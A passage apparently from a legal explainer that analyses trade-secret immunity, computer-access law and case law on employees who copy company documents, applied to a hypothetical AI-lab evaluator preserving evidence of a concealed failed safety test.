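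The company has to prove that the information is a trade secret. In *Comet v. XP Power*, the federal appeals court that covers California held that, under federal law, this includes proving that others could not readily find the information out. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Holds DTSA Plaintiffs Must Prove Their Trade Secrets* reports that, according to the same court, California's own trade-secret law instead requires the defendant to prove that others could. A company that sues under both laws could therefore lose the federal claim and win the state claim over the same document. The company must also show that it took measures to keep the information secret, which is easier. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* reports another appeals court's view that confidentiality agreements alone may be enough, at least at the start of a case.

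### Acquiring, disclosing and using a secret

Misappropriation, the act a company sues over, can mean acquiring a trade secret, disclosing it or using it.

Acquiring a trade secret is unlawful only if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The evaluator acquired the thread properly, because the company gave her access to it. But the company could argue that she acquired it a second time, improperly, by forwarding it to herself against the rules.

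An employee who learned a secret properly can still be liable for disclosing or using it if she knew she had a duty to protect it. Describing a training method to a friend from memory would count as disclosure. Without the immunity, handing a report to her own lawyer would too. In a typical case of use, an engineer builds his old employer's method into a new employer's product.

A company that wins can get an injunction and damages. If the employee acted willfully and maliciously, the judge can also award the company its legal fees and extra damages of up to twice the original amount. The company has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it.

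Copying or photographing a trade secret without authorization can also be a federal crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison. But the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that the prosecutor must prove the defendant intended to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and knew that this would injure the owner. An evaluator who copies a report only to show it to a regulator does not intend anyone to benefit economically from it.

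### What the immunity requires

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code gives an individual immunity from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade-secret law for a disclosure that meets several conditions.

She must disclose the secret in confidence. Posting a report on a public website and sending a regulator the link would not qualify.

The recipient must be an attorney, though not necessarily the employee's own, or a federal, state or local government official. She may reach an official "directly or indirectly", so her lawyer can pass the documents on. Foreign officials are not on the list, so an evaluator in California who sent a trade secret to the EU's AI Office could not count on the immunity if her employer sued her in the US.

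The immunity applies only if the employee's purpose is "solely" to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law". The suspected violation can be of any law, and she keeps the immunity even if the company turns out to have complied. The immunity does not cover her if she thinks the company's conduct is dangerous but does not suspect that it is illegal.

The same section also allows an employee to include a trade secret in a complaint or other court document if she files it under seal, which keeps the public from reading it. If she sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, she may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files it under seal and otherwise discloses it only under a court order.

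Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract about trade secrets or confidential information that an employee, contractor or consultant has signed or updated since 11 May 2016. A reference to the company's policy on reporting violations is enough. An employer that gives no notice can still sue, but it cannot collect the extra damages or its legal fees. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) cites *Xoran v. Luick* (2017), in which a company lost both for this reason. According to Whistleblower Network News, the law firm behind the 2024 SEC complaint also argued that OpenAI's agreements potentially violated section 1833(b). Even if that was right, a missing notice would have reduced what OpenAI could recover from an employee but would not have voided her agreement.

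Under the last clause, the immunity does not excuse acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". An employee who broke into a restricted system would still be liable for the break-in, even if she took what she found directly to a prosecutor.

### The boxes at Unum

The first reported decision on the immunity went against an employee who said he was preserving evidence. In September 2016, lawyers at the insurance company Unum interviewed Timothy Loftus, a director, for an internal investigation into how it handled claims. Later that week he left the office after hours with several boxes of documents and a laptop. He returned the laptop but kept the documents. His lawyer told Unum that Loftus had secured them so that nobody could destroy them during the investigations. The lawyer later added that Loftus had handed them over to get legal advice,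 including on whether Unum was complying with a settlement with regulators.

Unum sued, and Loftus asked the judge to dismiss the trade-secret claims, citing the immunity. The judge refused in December 2016 because he could not tell from Unum's complaint which documents Loftus had taken, whether all of them had gone to the lawyer, or whether Loftus had other plans for them. Seyfarth Shaw's *Federal Court Rejects Defend Trade Secrets Act Whistleblower Immunity Defense* (2016) interprets the ruling as requiring an employee to present evidence to justify the immunity.

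The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to give all the documents to the court, destroy their copies, and pass nothing to anyone else without the court's permission. The evidence survived, but Loftus no longer controlled it. According to the docket on PacerMonitor, the case closed in February 2017, before a trial could decide whether he qualified for the immunity.

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, criticized the decision in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017). He argued that Congress chose "immunity" to spare whistleblowers the lawsuit itself, since the cost of defending one is enough to deter people from consulting a lawyer. In his view, once an employee swears that she gave the documents only to a lawyer or an official to report or investigate a suspected violation, the company should have to produce concrete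 evidence that she used them for something else. He also objected that the order could stop Loftus from giving documents to the government and give Unum advance notice of a possible investigation.

Menell's reading fits the purpose of the law better than the judge's. But section 1833(b) has no procedure for ending a case early, and a departing employee planning to sell a company's secrets could swear the same thing. The company would then need evidence of his plans before it could legally demand his files.

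### Why the employee usually has to prove it

Courts have mostly followed the *Unum* approach. They treat the immunity as an affirmative defense, which the employee being sued must raise and prove, according to WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024). If she asks for an early dismissal, the judge assumes that the company's complaint is true, and the company has no reason to mention in it that she showed the documents only to her lawyer. She will therefore often have to go through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, which can take many months and cost more than she earns in that time.

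An employee has an easier time if she has already sued. Wendy Christian produced more than 22,000 pages of company documents in her discrimination case against her former employer, Lannett, which countersued over trade secrets. In 2018 the judge dismissed Lannett's claim because she had given the documents to her lawyers under a discovery order in her lawsuit. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) contrasts her case with that of Loftus, who had filed nothing that a judge could compare with the documents. The ruling is of limited use to the evaluator because few employees have a court order when they first see a lawyer.

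The best result for an employee so far came in *FirstEnergy Corp. v. Pircio* (2021), an Ohio federal case. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that checked financial controls at the energy company FirstEnergy. After news broke of a political corruption scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, he downloaded 57 FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. FirstEnergy and Clearsulting alleged that he did this after Clearsulting fired him. When Clearsulting demanded that he delete the files, his lawyer replied the next day that Pircio had shared them only with the lawyer and, through him, government officials.

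The companies attached that letter to their complaint, so the judge could read the defense in their own filing and dismissed the trade-secret claims before discovery. The companies speculated that Pircio had other, impure motives, but the judge held that these did not matter when nobody alleged a wider disclosure.

They also argued that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it improperly. The judge disagreed, reasoning that it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for giving documents to the government but not for obtaining them. He added that exceeding one's permission to open files isn't on the statute's list of improper means. That point could be challenged, because the list begins with "includes" and so may not be complete. The decision doesn't bind a judge in California, but it is the strongest authority the evaluator's lawyer could cite to defend the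 copying.

Employees have done worse when they took too much or waited too long:

- In *Thermo Fisher v. Arthur* (2023), a Missouri federal court refused to dismiss a claim against a man who had kept thousands of documents, when arguably only a fraction had anything to do with the violations he alleged.
- In *Argos v. Young* (2019), a whistleblower's lawyer had actually filed a case for him. The judge still let the company's claim go ahead because it alleged that much of what he took was irrelevant to that case, according to Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update*.
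- In *Merz v. Thomas*, an employee said he had downloaded files only to discuss them with a lawyer. The judge rejected the defense because nothing showed that he had taken them to one before the date on which he claimed to have deleted them, Fox Rothschild's *Court Looks Closely but Sees No Whistleblower Story* (2024) reports.

*Merz* is the most worrying of these for an employee who wants to keep a document just in case. Until she discloses it to someone on the statute's list, she has only an intention to disclose, and she may struggle to prove even that. The dates would support the evaluator's account if she photographed the thread on day 10 and saw a lawyer on day 11, but they would support the company's if she kept the photo for a year without showing it to anyone.

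### Claims the immunity does not stop

The immunity applies to trade-secret law. Littler's *Taking Company Documents to Support Whistleblowing*, written by lawyers who represent employers, notes that a company can still sue for breach of contract, breach of an employee's duty of loyalty, or conversion, which means wrongly taking someone's property. The immunity also doesn't cover information that isn't a trade secret. If the evaluator's thread has no value to a competitor, the company can't win a trade-secret claim, but it can still sue her for breach of contract, and she has no federal immunity.

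Because Pircio's employment agreement repeated the language of section 1833(b), the judge held that Clearsulting could not sue him under the contract for conduct that the immunity protected. Many agreements signed since 2016 contain similar wording, since employers have to give notice of the immunity. The evaluator should check whether her agreement only mentions the immunity or actually allows the disclosures it covers.

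Without such wording, she would have to argue that enforcing the contract violates public policy. A California federal court rejected both that argument and the immunity defense in a case against a former Anheuser-Busch employee, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Second Shot at Anti-SLAPP Motion Fails in Trade Secrets Dispute* (2017). Other judges have been more receptive to the public-policy argument.

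### Computer-access law

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a police database, though his department allowed searches only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the act, because he was entitled to use the database and his improper purpose did not change that. A person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

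The evaluator belonged to the chat thread, so taking a screenshot of it should not violate the federal act, but opening the manager's mailbox with a borrowed password would. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put a file off limits or a technical barrier is required, so an evaluator who finds another team's restricted folder unlocked could still violate the act by opening it.

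Authorization can also end with the job. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a former executive whose associates had used a current employee's password after the company revoked their own access. The judge in Pircio's case threw out the federal computer claim even though the companies alleged that Pircio downloaded the files after his dismissal. But that ruling came three months before *Van Buren* and relied mainly on a regional appeals court's view that the act is aimed at hacking, and Clearsulting had conceded that Pircio was not a hacker. A dismissed employee would be unwise to treat an account that still works as permission to use it.

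California Penal Code section 502 is a greater risk for someone who copies a document she is allowed to read. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes, copies or uses data from it. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the same appeals court held that the access itself does not have to be unauthorized. An employee who logs in normally and then copies data against company rules may therefore break the state law without breaking the federal one. In *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), a California state court read another part of section 502 more narrowly and ruled for a police officer who had looked up celebrities in a police database.

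Section 502 exempts acts within the scope of an employee's job, meaning those reasonably necessary to her work. Saving the thread to a company folder while writing up the failed test would probably qualify, but emailing it home for her own protection probably would not. A violation can be a crime, and a company that suffers damage or loss from one can sue for compensation and legal fees. The trade-secret immunity is not a defense to a criminal charge or a lawsuit under Section 502.

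### One report, four recipients

Suppose the evaluator has a copy of the full evaluation report, including the failed test and the company's method for running it. Suppose also that the report is a trade secret and she suspects the company broke SB 53 by leaving the test out of its published summary.

| Recipient | She suspects a violation of law | She sees a danger but suspects no violation |
|---|---|---|
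| Her lawyer | Immunity applies | Immunity does not apply, though the lawyer must keep the report confidential |
| California attorney general | Immunity applies | Immunity does not apply, though SB 53 may protect her job |
| Outside safety organization | Immunity probably does not apply | Immunity does not apply |
| Journalist | Immunity does not apply | Immunity does not apply |

Congress meant to protect the first two transfers, as long as she makes them in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She should tell her lawyer which law she thinks the company broke, because the judge in *Unum* found it unclear what violation Loftus suspected.

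A safety organization is neither a government official nor an attorney. If the employee consults the organization's lawyer in confidence about the violation, the immunity should apply to that conversation. She could also argue that she was reaching the attorney general "indirectly" if the organization only forwarded the report. That argument would fail if the organization's researchers studied the report for their own project or quoted it in a campaign.

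Section 1833(b) does not protect an employee who gives the report to a journalist, however serious the violation. In a recent contract case, Joshua Callington, an auditor at the inspection company UL, had told *The New York Times* that UL was failing to detect migrant child labor at its customers' suppliers. UL alleged that he had taken more than 76,000 documents and given some to the newspaper. He asked the court to dismiss the case early under an Oregon law meant to stop lawsuits that punish public speech. In August 2025 a federal judge in Illinois agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest but held that whistleblower laws did not excuse him from his confidentiality agreements, according to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025). The ruling did not interpret section 1833(b), but the judge also distinguished disclosures to the government from disclosures to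 the press.

If the attorney general later concludes that the company broke no law, the evaluator keeps her immunity, because she only had to suspect a violation. Her position is much weaker if she never suspected one and reported the model only because it was dangerous. SB 53 may protect that report, but the federal immunity would not cover the trade secrets in it. Her lawyer would have to argue that a company can't use trade-secret law to punish a report that state law protects. A judge might well agree, but neither law settles the question.

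### xAI's suit against an engineer

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, is a more typical trade-secret case. xAI filed it in a California federal court on 28 August 2025. It alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code base to a personal cloud account, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) describes him as having intended to join OpenAI, which xAI sued separately and, by June 2026, unsuccessfully. xAI's case against Li was about competition, and neither side is reported to have described the copying as whistleblowing.

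On those allegations, section 1833(b) would not protect Li. A whole code base is far more than anyone would need to show a regulator one violation, and nothing suggests that he gave it to a lawyer or an official to report one. By contrast, an evaluator who gave her lawyer a single report about a failed test would have a strong claim to the immunity.

She could still face most of the claims that xAI brought, because only one of its four counts was for misappropriation of trade secrets. The others were for breach of contract, violation of section 502 and fraud. Li had signed a termination certificate on 1 August, and PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology* reports xAI's allegation that he falsely claimed in it to have complied with his obligations. The evaluator would risk the same accusation if she signed such a certificate while she still had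 a photo of the thread on her phone, even if only her lawyer had seen the photo.

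## When have courts excused employees who copied company documents?

Even if trade-secret law protects the evaluator when she gives her lawyer a photo of the thread, her employer may fire her for taking the photo or sue her for breach of contract. Her defense would rely on a scattered set of cases about self-help discovery, in which an employee copies company documents as evidence without going through a court. The employees in the main cases worked for insurers, banks, manufacturers and a school board, not AI labs.

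Judges in these cases have to weigh enforcing confidentiality against preserving evidence. Excusing all copying would let anyone break a confidentiality agreement and call it whistleblowing afterwards, while excusing none would let a company control the only evidence of its own misconduct. Courts normally avoid the problem through discovery, but that works only if there is a lawsuit and the documents still exist.

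Courts consider whether to excuse copying in several kinds of dispute. A fired employee may argue that the copying was protected, so firing her for it was retaliation. A company may sue her for breach of contract, and she may answer that enforcing the contract would violate public policy. Or the company may discover the copying only after it has fired her, and argue that it owes her less as a result. She can win on one of these arguments and lose on another, even when both concern the same document.

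### Tests from discrimination cases

Kathleen Niswander, a claims manager at Cincinnati Insurance, joined a lawsuit accusing the company of paying women less than men. Her lawyers asked all the plaintiffs for any documents that might support their claims, according to Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case Involving an Employee's Disclosure* (2008). Niswander, who worked from home, sent them work papers containing customers' confidential information. The company fired her in December 2005 after learning what she had sent, according to Judge Gilman's opinion for a federal appeals court.

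In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the court listed six factors for deciding whether the law protects an employee who hands over confidential documents:

1. how she obtained them
2. to whom she gave them
3. what they contained, including how sensitive they were and how relevant to her claim
4. why she handed them over, including whether she was answering a discovery request
5. the scope of the employer's privacy policy
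6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

The first two factors favored Niswander because she had received the papers through her job and given them only to her lawyers. But she admitted that the papers did not show unequal pay. She had sent them to jog her memory of times when she thought the company had retaliated against her, and she could have written those memories down instead. The court ruled for the company.

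The evaluator has a stronger argument on relevance because her thread records the decision she would be reporting. A note could preserve her memory of the decision, but not the manager's own words.

New Jersey's highest court adopted a looser test in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, who ran human resources at a manufacturing company, believed it had wrongly promoted a man over her. Fisher Phillips' *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets* describes how she searched company files for signs of discrimination and collected 1,800 pages, some with Social Security numbers and salaries. Someone later gave her a document about the man's job performance, and she gave that to her lawyers too. After they used it at a deposition, where witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath before trial, the company fired her.

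The New Jersey Supreme Court reinstated a jury verdict in Quinlan's favor on a narrow ground. Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim for Employee* explains that copying the appraisal was not protected in the circumstances, but her lawyers' use of it at the deposition was. The company could therefore have fired her for the copying, but not for that use.

Under *Quinlan*, a judge considers all the circumstances. The Employer Handbook's *Can employees use your confidential documents to prove discrimination?* lists several, including how the employee got the document, what she did with it, and what it contained. The judge also considers whether the company had a clear confidentiality policy and enforced it, how much the disclosure disrupted the business, and why the employee copied the document instead of describing it so that her lawyer could request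 it in discovery. Finally, the judge weighs the purposes of discrimination law against the legitimate rights of employers.

Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers with Little Protection* (2010) called this a "murky multifaceted balancing test" that leaves employers with little guidance. The criticism is fair, but the uncertainty is worse for employees, because an employer can ask its lawyers before it fires someone, while an employee usually has to decide whether to copy a document before she has a lawyer.

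*Quinlan* also does not prevent prosecution. Ivonne Saavedra, who worked for a New Jersey school board, took hundreds of confidential documents to support her discrimination and whistleblower claims. Some were originals, and some contained students' medical and financial information, according to Seyfarth. A grand jury indicted her for official misconduct and theft of public documents. She asked the courts to dismiss the charges, citing *Quinlan*. Epstein Becker Green's *Court's Ruling That Employees Have No Blanket Entitlement* reports that an appeals court refused in 2013, over a dissent.

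In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the state's highest court also let the prosecution continue. The *Quinlan* ruling covered when an employer may punish an employee for taking documents, not when taking them is a crime. Saavedra could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to them. Both charges depended on her public job or the public records she took, so an evaluator at a private lab would not face those charges. Saavedra also took originals, which made her conduct look more like theft because it deprived the school board of its records.

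### Taking too much

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a much larger set of copied files in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011). Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a defense contractor, copied nearly 11 gigabytes, or tens of thousands of pages, before she lost her job. She looked only at the file names, according to the Southern District of California's later decision in *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017). The files included trade secrets, legal advice and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

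Cafasso sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. The company countersued for breach of her confidentiality agreement and won. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result. It saw "some merit" in a public-policy exception for whistleblowers but did not decide whether to adopt one, because no reasonable exception would cover her "vast and indiscriminate" copying. If it did adopt one, employees would have to show why removing the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue their claim.

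In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal judge in Virginia, applying California law, enforced a confidentiality agreement against an employee who said his employer had retaliated against him for whistleblowing. In the judge's view, public policy did not allow disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow full" of company documents because some might help them expose a violation. He worried that any employee could take files and later claim to have needed them for a lawsuit.

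Two California federal judges have excused whistleblowers who took documents related to their claims. In *Ruhe v. Masimo* (2012), whistleblowers attached company documents to their complaint despite their nondisclosure agreements. The judge let the documents stay in the complaint because the whistleblowers had taken only what was relevant to the alleged fraud. In *Siebert v. Gene Security Network* (2013), another judge held that a company could not enforce a duty "not to retain or disclose" the documents underlying the whistleblower's case.

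*Siebert* is particularly useful to the evaluator because it covers keeping documents as well as disclosing them. But both cases arose under the False Claims Act, so they would be most comparable to hers if her lab had defrauded the government, for instance by using a false safety report to sell a model to a federal agency.

### The auditor who sent files to his mother

Charles Erhart's dispute with BofI Federal Bank resembles the evaluator's more closely than any of these. He was an internal auditor at the San Diego bank, since renamed Axos, and he believed managers were hiding problems from regulators. According to his account in the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), managers told him and his supervisor to remove a finding from an audit report. He said that when they refused, managers told him to mark the whole report as attorney-client privileged because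 people suing the bank might otherwise obtain it. He also said managers told audit staff not to put concerns in writing. The bank denied wrongdoing and portrayed him as a rogue auditor who handled confidential information recklessly.

Erhart reported his concerns to the SEC and to the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. He printed documents, emailed files to himself and copied others onto a USB drive. After his supervisor suddenly resigned in March 2015, Erhart feared the bank would destroy records, and he emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' Social Security numbers. The bank fired him that June. When he sued in October, *The New York Times* reported his claims, shares in the bank's parent company fell 30 percent, and the bank countersued within days.

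In February 2017, Judge Cynthia Bashant considered separately whether whistleblower law could excuse each thing he had done with the bank's information.

| What Erhart did, or allegedly did | Ruling in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Gave information to the two regulators | Protected, so the bank could not enforce the agreement against him for it |
| Took the bank's files | A jury had to decide whether this was reasonably necessary to support his allegations |
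| Emailed the spreadsheet to his mother and opened files on his girlfriend's computer | A jury had to decide whether he was protecting relevant information from a risk of destruction that he reasonably perceived |
| Gave confidential information to the press | Not protected, if the bank could prove that he did it |
| Included confidential information in his public lawsuit | Depended on whether he reasonably needed to include it to bring his claims |

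Bashant took the "reasonably necessary" test from *Cafasso* and, like the Ninth Circuit, put the burden of meeting it on the employee. Erhart swore that he had properly accessed every document in the course of his work and that each related to something he had reported. The judge had seen lists of the files and thought many appeared relevant. She ruled only that a reasonable jury could excuse him for taking them. JD Supra's *California District Court Addresses* noted that she had little precedent for even that ruling.

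In 2020 she narrowed the bank's case. California's trade-secret statute replaces most other civil claims over taking confidential business information, even when that information is not a trade secret. It does not replace contract claims. The bank therefore could not sue Erhart for taking its ordinary business records under claims such as conversion or breach of the duty of loyalty. It could still bring those claims over the personal information of customers and employees.

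A photo containing users' personal data or a colleague's medical details is therefore riskier for the evaluator than one showing only the failed test. The ruling also gives employers a way to prove damages when nobody has misused the copied information. Bashant accepted that a jury could count what the bank spent on having an outside firm examine Erhart's laptop and other devices.

Bashant was less receptive to Erhart's complaint that a manager had told him not to put a concern in writing. In her view, he had not shown how that instruction violated the federal rules on company books and records, or any other law. Telling an AI lab employee to keep safety concerns out of chat may likewise not be illegal in itself. But Bashant let the jury consider whether Erhart reasonably believed the bank was withholding information from its regulator.

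After a three-week trial in 2022, the jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims, including breach of contract, according to the Southern District of California's *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2023). The jury awarded Erhart $1 million for retaliation and $500,000 because the bank's chief executive had told investors that Erhart was incompetent. Erhart could not recover lost pay because he had not given the bank an estimate before trial. A second jury refused to award punitive damages. Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict and Awards $2.4 Million* reports that the judge also ordered the bank to pay $2.4 million toward Erhart's legal fees.

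The verdict shows that an employee can copy files, send some to a relative and still defeat a contract claim at trial. But juries do not explain their verdicts, so the jurors may have found the copying reasonably necessary, or they may have thought it did the bank no harm.

The appeal did not settle whether Erhart's copying was lawful either. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the award in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025), but its opinion does not address that question and does not bind later courts. The bank had also sued Erhart's mother and former girlfriend, and the court held that jurors could treat those lawsuits as a sign of hostility toward him. The Supreme Court refused to hear the bank's appeal on 6 October 2025, according to Law360's *BofI Federal Bank, Petitioner v. Charles Matthew Erhart* (2025). That was more than 10 years after the bank fired Erhart.

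### What judges look for

Courts are more likely to excuse employees who copy documents they already use in their work. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), an employee who had just missed a promotion searched his supervisor's desk in the evening, supposedly to find his own personnel file. He copied a list ranking colleagues for layoffs and later showed it to one of them. The Ninth Circuit held that discrimination law did not protect his conduct, partly because rummaging through the desk was a serious breach of trust. The evaluator received the thread as a participant, so the company could not make the same accusation.

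Which documents an employee copies matters just as much. There is no fixed page limit, and Quinlan won despite taking 1,800 pages, though not because the court approved of the copying. An employee should be able to explain what each document proves. Erhart could at least try to do that, but Cafasso had copied documents she never opened, so she could not have explained them.

Employees who choose documents carefully can still lose protection by giving them to the wrong person. Judges have been most protective of disclosures to regulators, and Niswander's delivery to her own lawyers counted in her favor. O'Day had no good explanation for showing the list to a colleague. Joshua Callington, whose employer accused him of giving documents to *The New York Times*, could not get the employer's contract suit dismissed early. Erhart's mother was an unusual recipient, but she had nothing to gain from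 the spreadsheet, opened the email only briefly, and did not share it.

Sending documents to a government whistleblower program can help an employee's case even when the documents contain sensitive personal data. In *Vannoy v. Celanese* (2011), an employee took company documents, including colleagues' Social Security numbers, and used them in a submission to the Internal Revenue Service. His breach of company policy did not automatically defeat his claim. The Administrative Review Board, which decides Sarbanes-Oxley appeals within the Labor Department, overturned a ruling for the company and ordered a hearing on whether this was the kind of information Congress wanted whistleblowers to provide and whether he had transferred it in a protected way.

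A judge will also ask what else the employee could have done. If a lawsuit is already under way, the employee can usually request a document instead of taking it. Otherwise, the company may say she could have reported the problem internally, described the document to a regulator, or had her lawyer ask the company to preserve it. The evaluator needs a specific reason why each of these would have failed, and the most obvious is the 30-day timer.

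### Does imminent deletion justify copying?

Employees often say they copied documents to save them from destruction. Timothy Loftus, who took boxes of records from the insurer Unum, gave this reason through his lawyer, and Erhart gave it in a sworn statement. Whistleblower lawyers also make this argument. Berger Montague's *Another Court Provides Strong Support for Whistleblower Use of Confidential Employer Documents* (2017) highlights that the judge in Erhart's case specifically recognized the danger that documents might be destroyed.

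At least two federal courts have given the argument weight. In the 2017 ruling, the Southern District of California reasoned that letting whistleblowers take documents reduces the chance that someone will destroy the evidence before an investigation begins. Judge Bashant cited Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shredded two tons of documents as the SEC prepared to investigate its client Enron. She held that the bank could not enforce the confidentiality agreement against Erhart for emailing relevant information to his mother if he did it to protect the information because he reasonably believed it was at risk of being destroyed.

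In the other case, *Deltek v. Department of Labor* (2016), an employee forwarded company documents to a home email account she shared with her husband. A Labor Department judge found that she had sent only documents relevant to her reports and had reasonably feared that colleagues might shred them. The company's general counsel had also told her to gather information to support her complaint. A federal appeals court agreed that the company would not have been justified in firing her for protecting a few relevant documents. But the court was deferring to the judge's factual findings, and few employees have such an instruction from their company's general counsel.

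Both employees feared that someone would deliberately destroy evidence. Erhart said he had seen managers delete or alter information before, and he had heard that the bank was breaking into the locked cabinets at his desk. The evaluator has no similar reason to suspect deliberate destruction. Her company's system deletes every thread after 30 days, regardless of its subject.

The company would argue that she loses because of this difference. Routine deletion is lawful until a duty to preserve arises, and nobody designed the timer to hide her thread. If a timer alone justified copying, every employee of a company with a short retention policy could copy any chat that might someday matter. The Ninth Circuit raised a similar concern in *Cafasso*, that too broad an exception would make confidentiality agreements unenforceable.

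The evaluator could answer that automatic deletion makes the loss more certain. Erhart could only suspect that the bank would destroy records, but the evaluator knows the date her thread will disappear. An investigator who arrives on day 31 will not find the thread, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. Bashant's reasoning concerned the loss of evidence before an investigation, so it applies to automatic deletion as well as deliberate destruction.

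Her answer is persuasive about the risk but less so about the alternatives. An employee who fears deliberate destruction has good reason not to ask the company to keep a document, since the request might prompt someone to destroy it. But if the document is due to be deleted automatically, a request could stop the deletion. The company would ask why her lawyer did not send one, and "I was worried about my job" may not satisfy a judge, because retaliation claims are supposed to protect her.

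She has a stronger reply if the manager who agreed to hide the test could also delete the thread by hand. Then she could lose the thread to either the timer or the manager, and warning the company might make the manager more likely to delete it. A screenshot taken on day 29, after she had tried and failed to find a lawyer, also looks much more necessary than one taken on day 2. Neither *Erhart* nor *Deltek* decides whether a routine timer is enough to excuse copying, so she would be asking a judge to extend them.

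An employee who says she was saving evidence also needs to leave the company's copy alone. The *Erhart Order* (2016) quotes Erhart's explanation that he deleted emails and documents from his work laptop to make it harder for the bank "to follow our audit trail". He had already given documents from the laptop to the regulator. A forensic examination found that he had deleted about 3,100 files and folders, and the bank accused him of breaking California's computer-access law. He had to defend the deletions before a jury, which rejected the bank's claim, but they had made it much easier for the bank to question his motives.

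### When the company finds the copy later

Suppose the company fires the evaluator for reporting the failed test and learns about her photo only during the lawsuit. It cannot say that it fired her for taking the photo, because it did not yet know about the photo. It can still argue that it would have fired her once it found out. Lawyers call this the after-acquired evidence defense.

The Supreme Court set the rule in *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995). Christine McKennon, a 62-year-old secretary at a newspaper company, lost her job after 30 years and sued for age discrimination. She later admitted under questioning that in her last year she had copied confidential financial documents and shown them to her husband. She called them "insurance" in case the company tried to push her out because of her age.

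The Court held unanimously that her copying did not excuse discrimination, so she could still win, but the copying reduced what she could recover. An employer that proves it would have fired the employee for the misconduct alone generally does not have to rehire her or pay her for future lost earnings. It normally owes back pay only from the date it fired her to the date it discovered the misconduct.

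If the evaluator earned $25,000 a month and a judge decided her case two years after the dismissal, she might claim $600,000 in back pay, less what she earned elsewhere. If the company discovered the photo six months after the dismissal, she might claim only $150,000, less her other earnings in those months. The cutoff would probably apply to equity too, so she could lose shares due to vest after the discovery. *McKennon* does not set the same limit on damages for emotional distress, which made up part of Erhart's award. The California Supreme Court adopted a similar approach for state discrimination claims in *Salas v. Sierra Chemical* (2014).

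A company that says it would have fired an employee for copying documents has to prove it, and a strict written policy may not be enough. In *Deltek*, the employer failed because the employee took only a few documents, they were relevant, and she had reason to fear losing them. The Ninth Circuit was similarly skeptical in Erhart's case, where the bank said it would have fired anyone who failed to return from medical leave but gave no example of having done so. A lab would have the same difficulty if its engineers regularly photographed their screens and it had never fired anyone for it.

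If the company already knows about the photo when it fires her, it can argue that it would have fired her for the photo even if she had reported nothing. If it proved this by clear and convincing evidence, as Sarbanes-Oxley and section 1102.5 require, she would lose the entire retaliation claim, not just part of the damages.

### One thread or the whole channel

In one version of the example, the evaluator saves the single thread on day 28 and gives it only to her lawyer, who is helping her report a suspected violation of SB 53. In the other, she exports the entire channel, with two years of messages among 40 colleagues, and gives that to the same lawyer. The table applies the six *Niswander* factors to both versions.

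| Factor | One thread | Whole channel |
|---|---|---|
| How she obtained it | She took part in the conversation | She had access, but may never have read most of it |
| Who received it | Her lawyer | Her lawyer |
| Content | Shows the decision she is reporting | Mostly irrelevant, with training methods, personal details and perhaps legal advice |
| Reason | To support one specific report | To search for problems later |
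| Company policy | Probably forbids the copy | Almost certainly forbids the export |
| Other ways to preserve it | A request to the company, unless that would have prompted the manager to delete it | The same, and the timer does not explain why she took unrelated messages |

If she copied only one thread, she has a reasonable chance of persuading a California federal judge to let a jury decide, as Judge Bashant did in Erhart's case. She would still face a trial, and the company could fire her long before then. Her defense, like any based on public policy, would be weaker if the manager's decision broke no law.

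If she exported the whole channel, she would probably lose on the contract claim under *Cafasso*, because she has to justify everything she took, not just the good evidence. She might say that she exported it to show the thread in context, which is a fair point if the discussion of the failed test ran across several threads over a week. That would justify copying those threads, including any messages that support the manager's side, but not two years of unrelated work.

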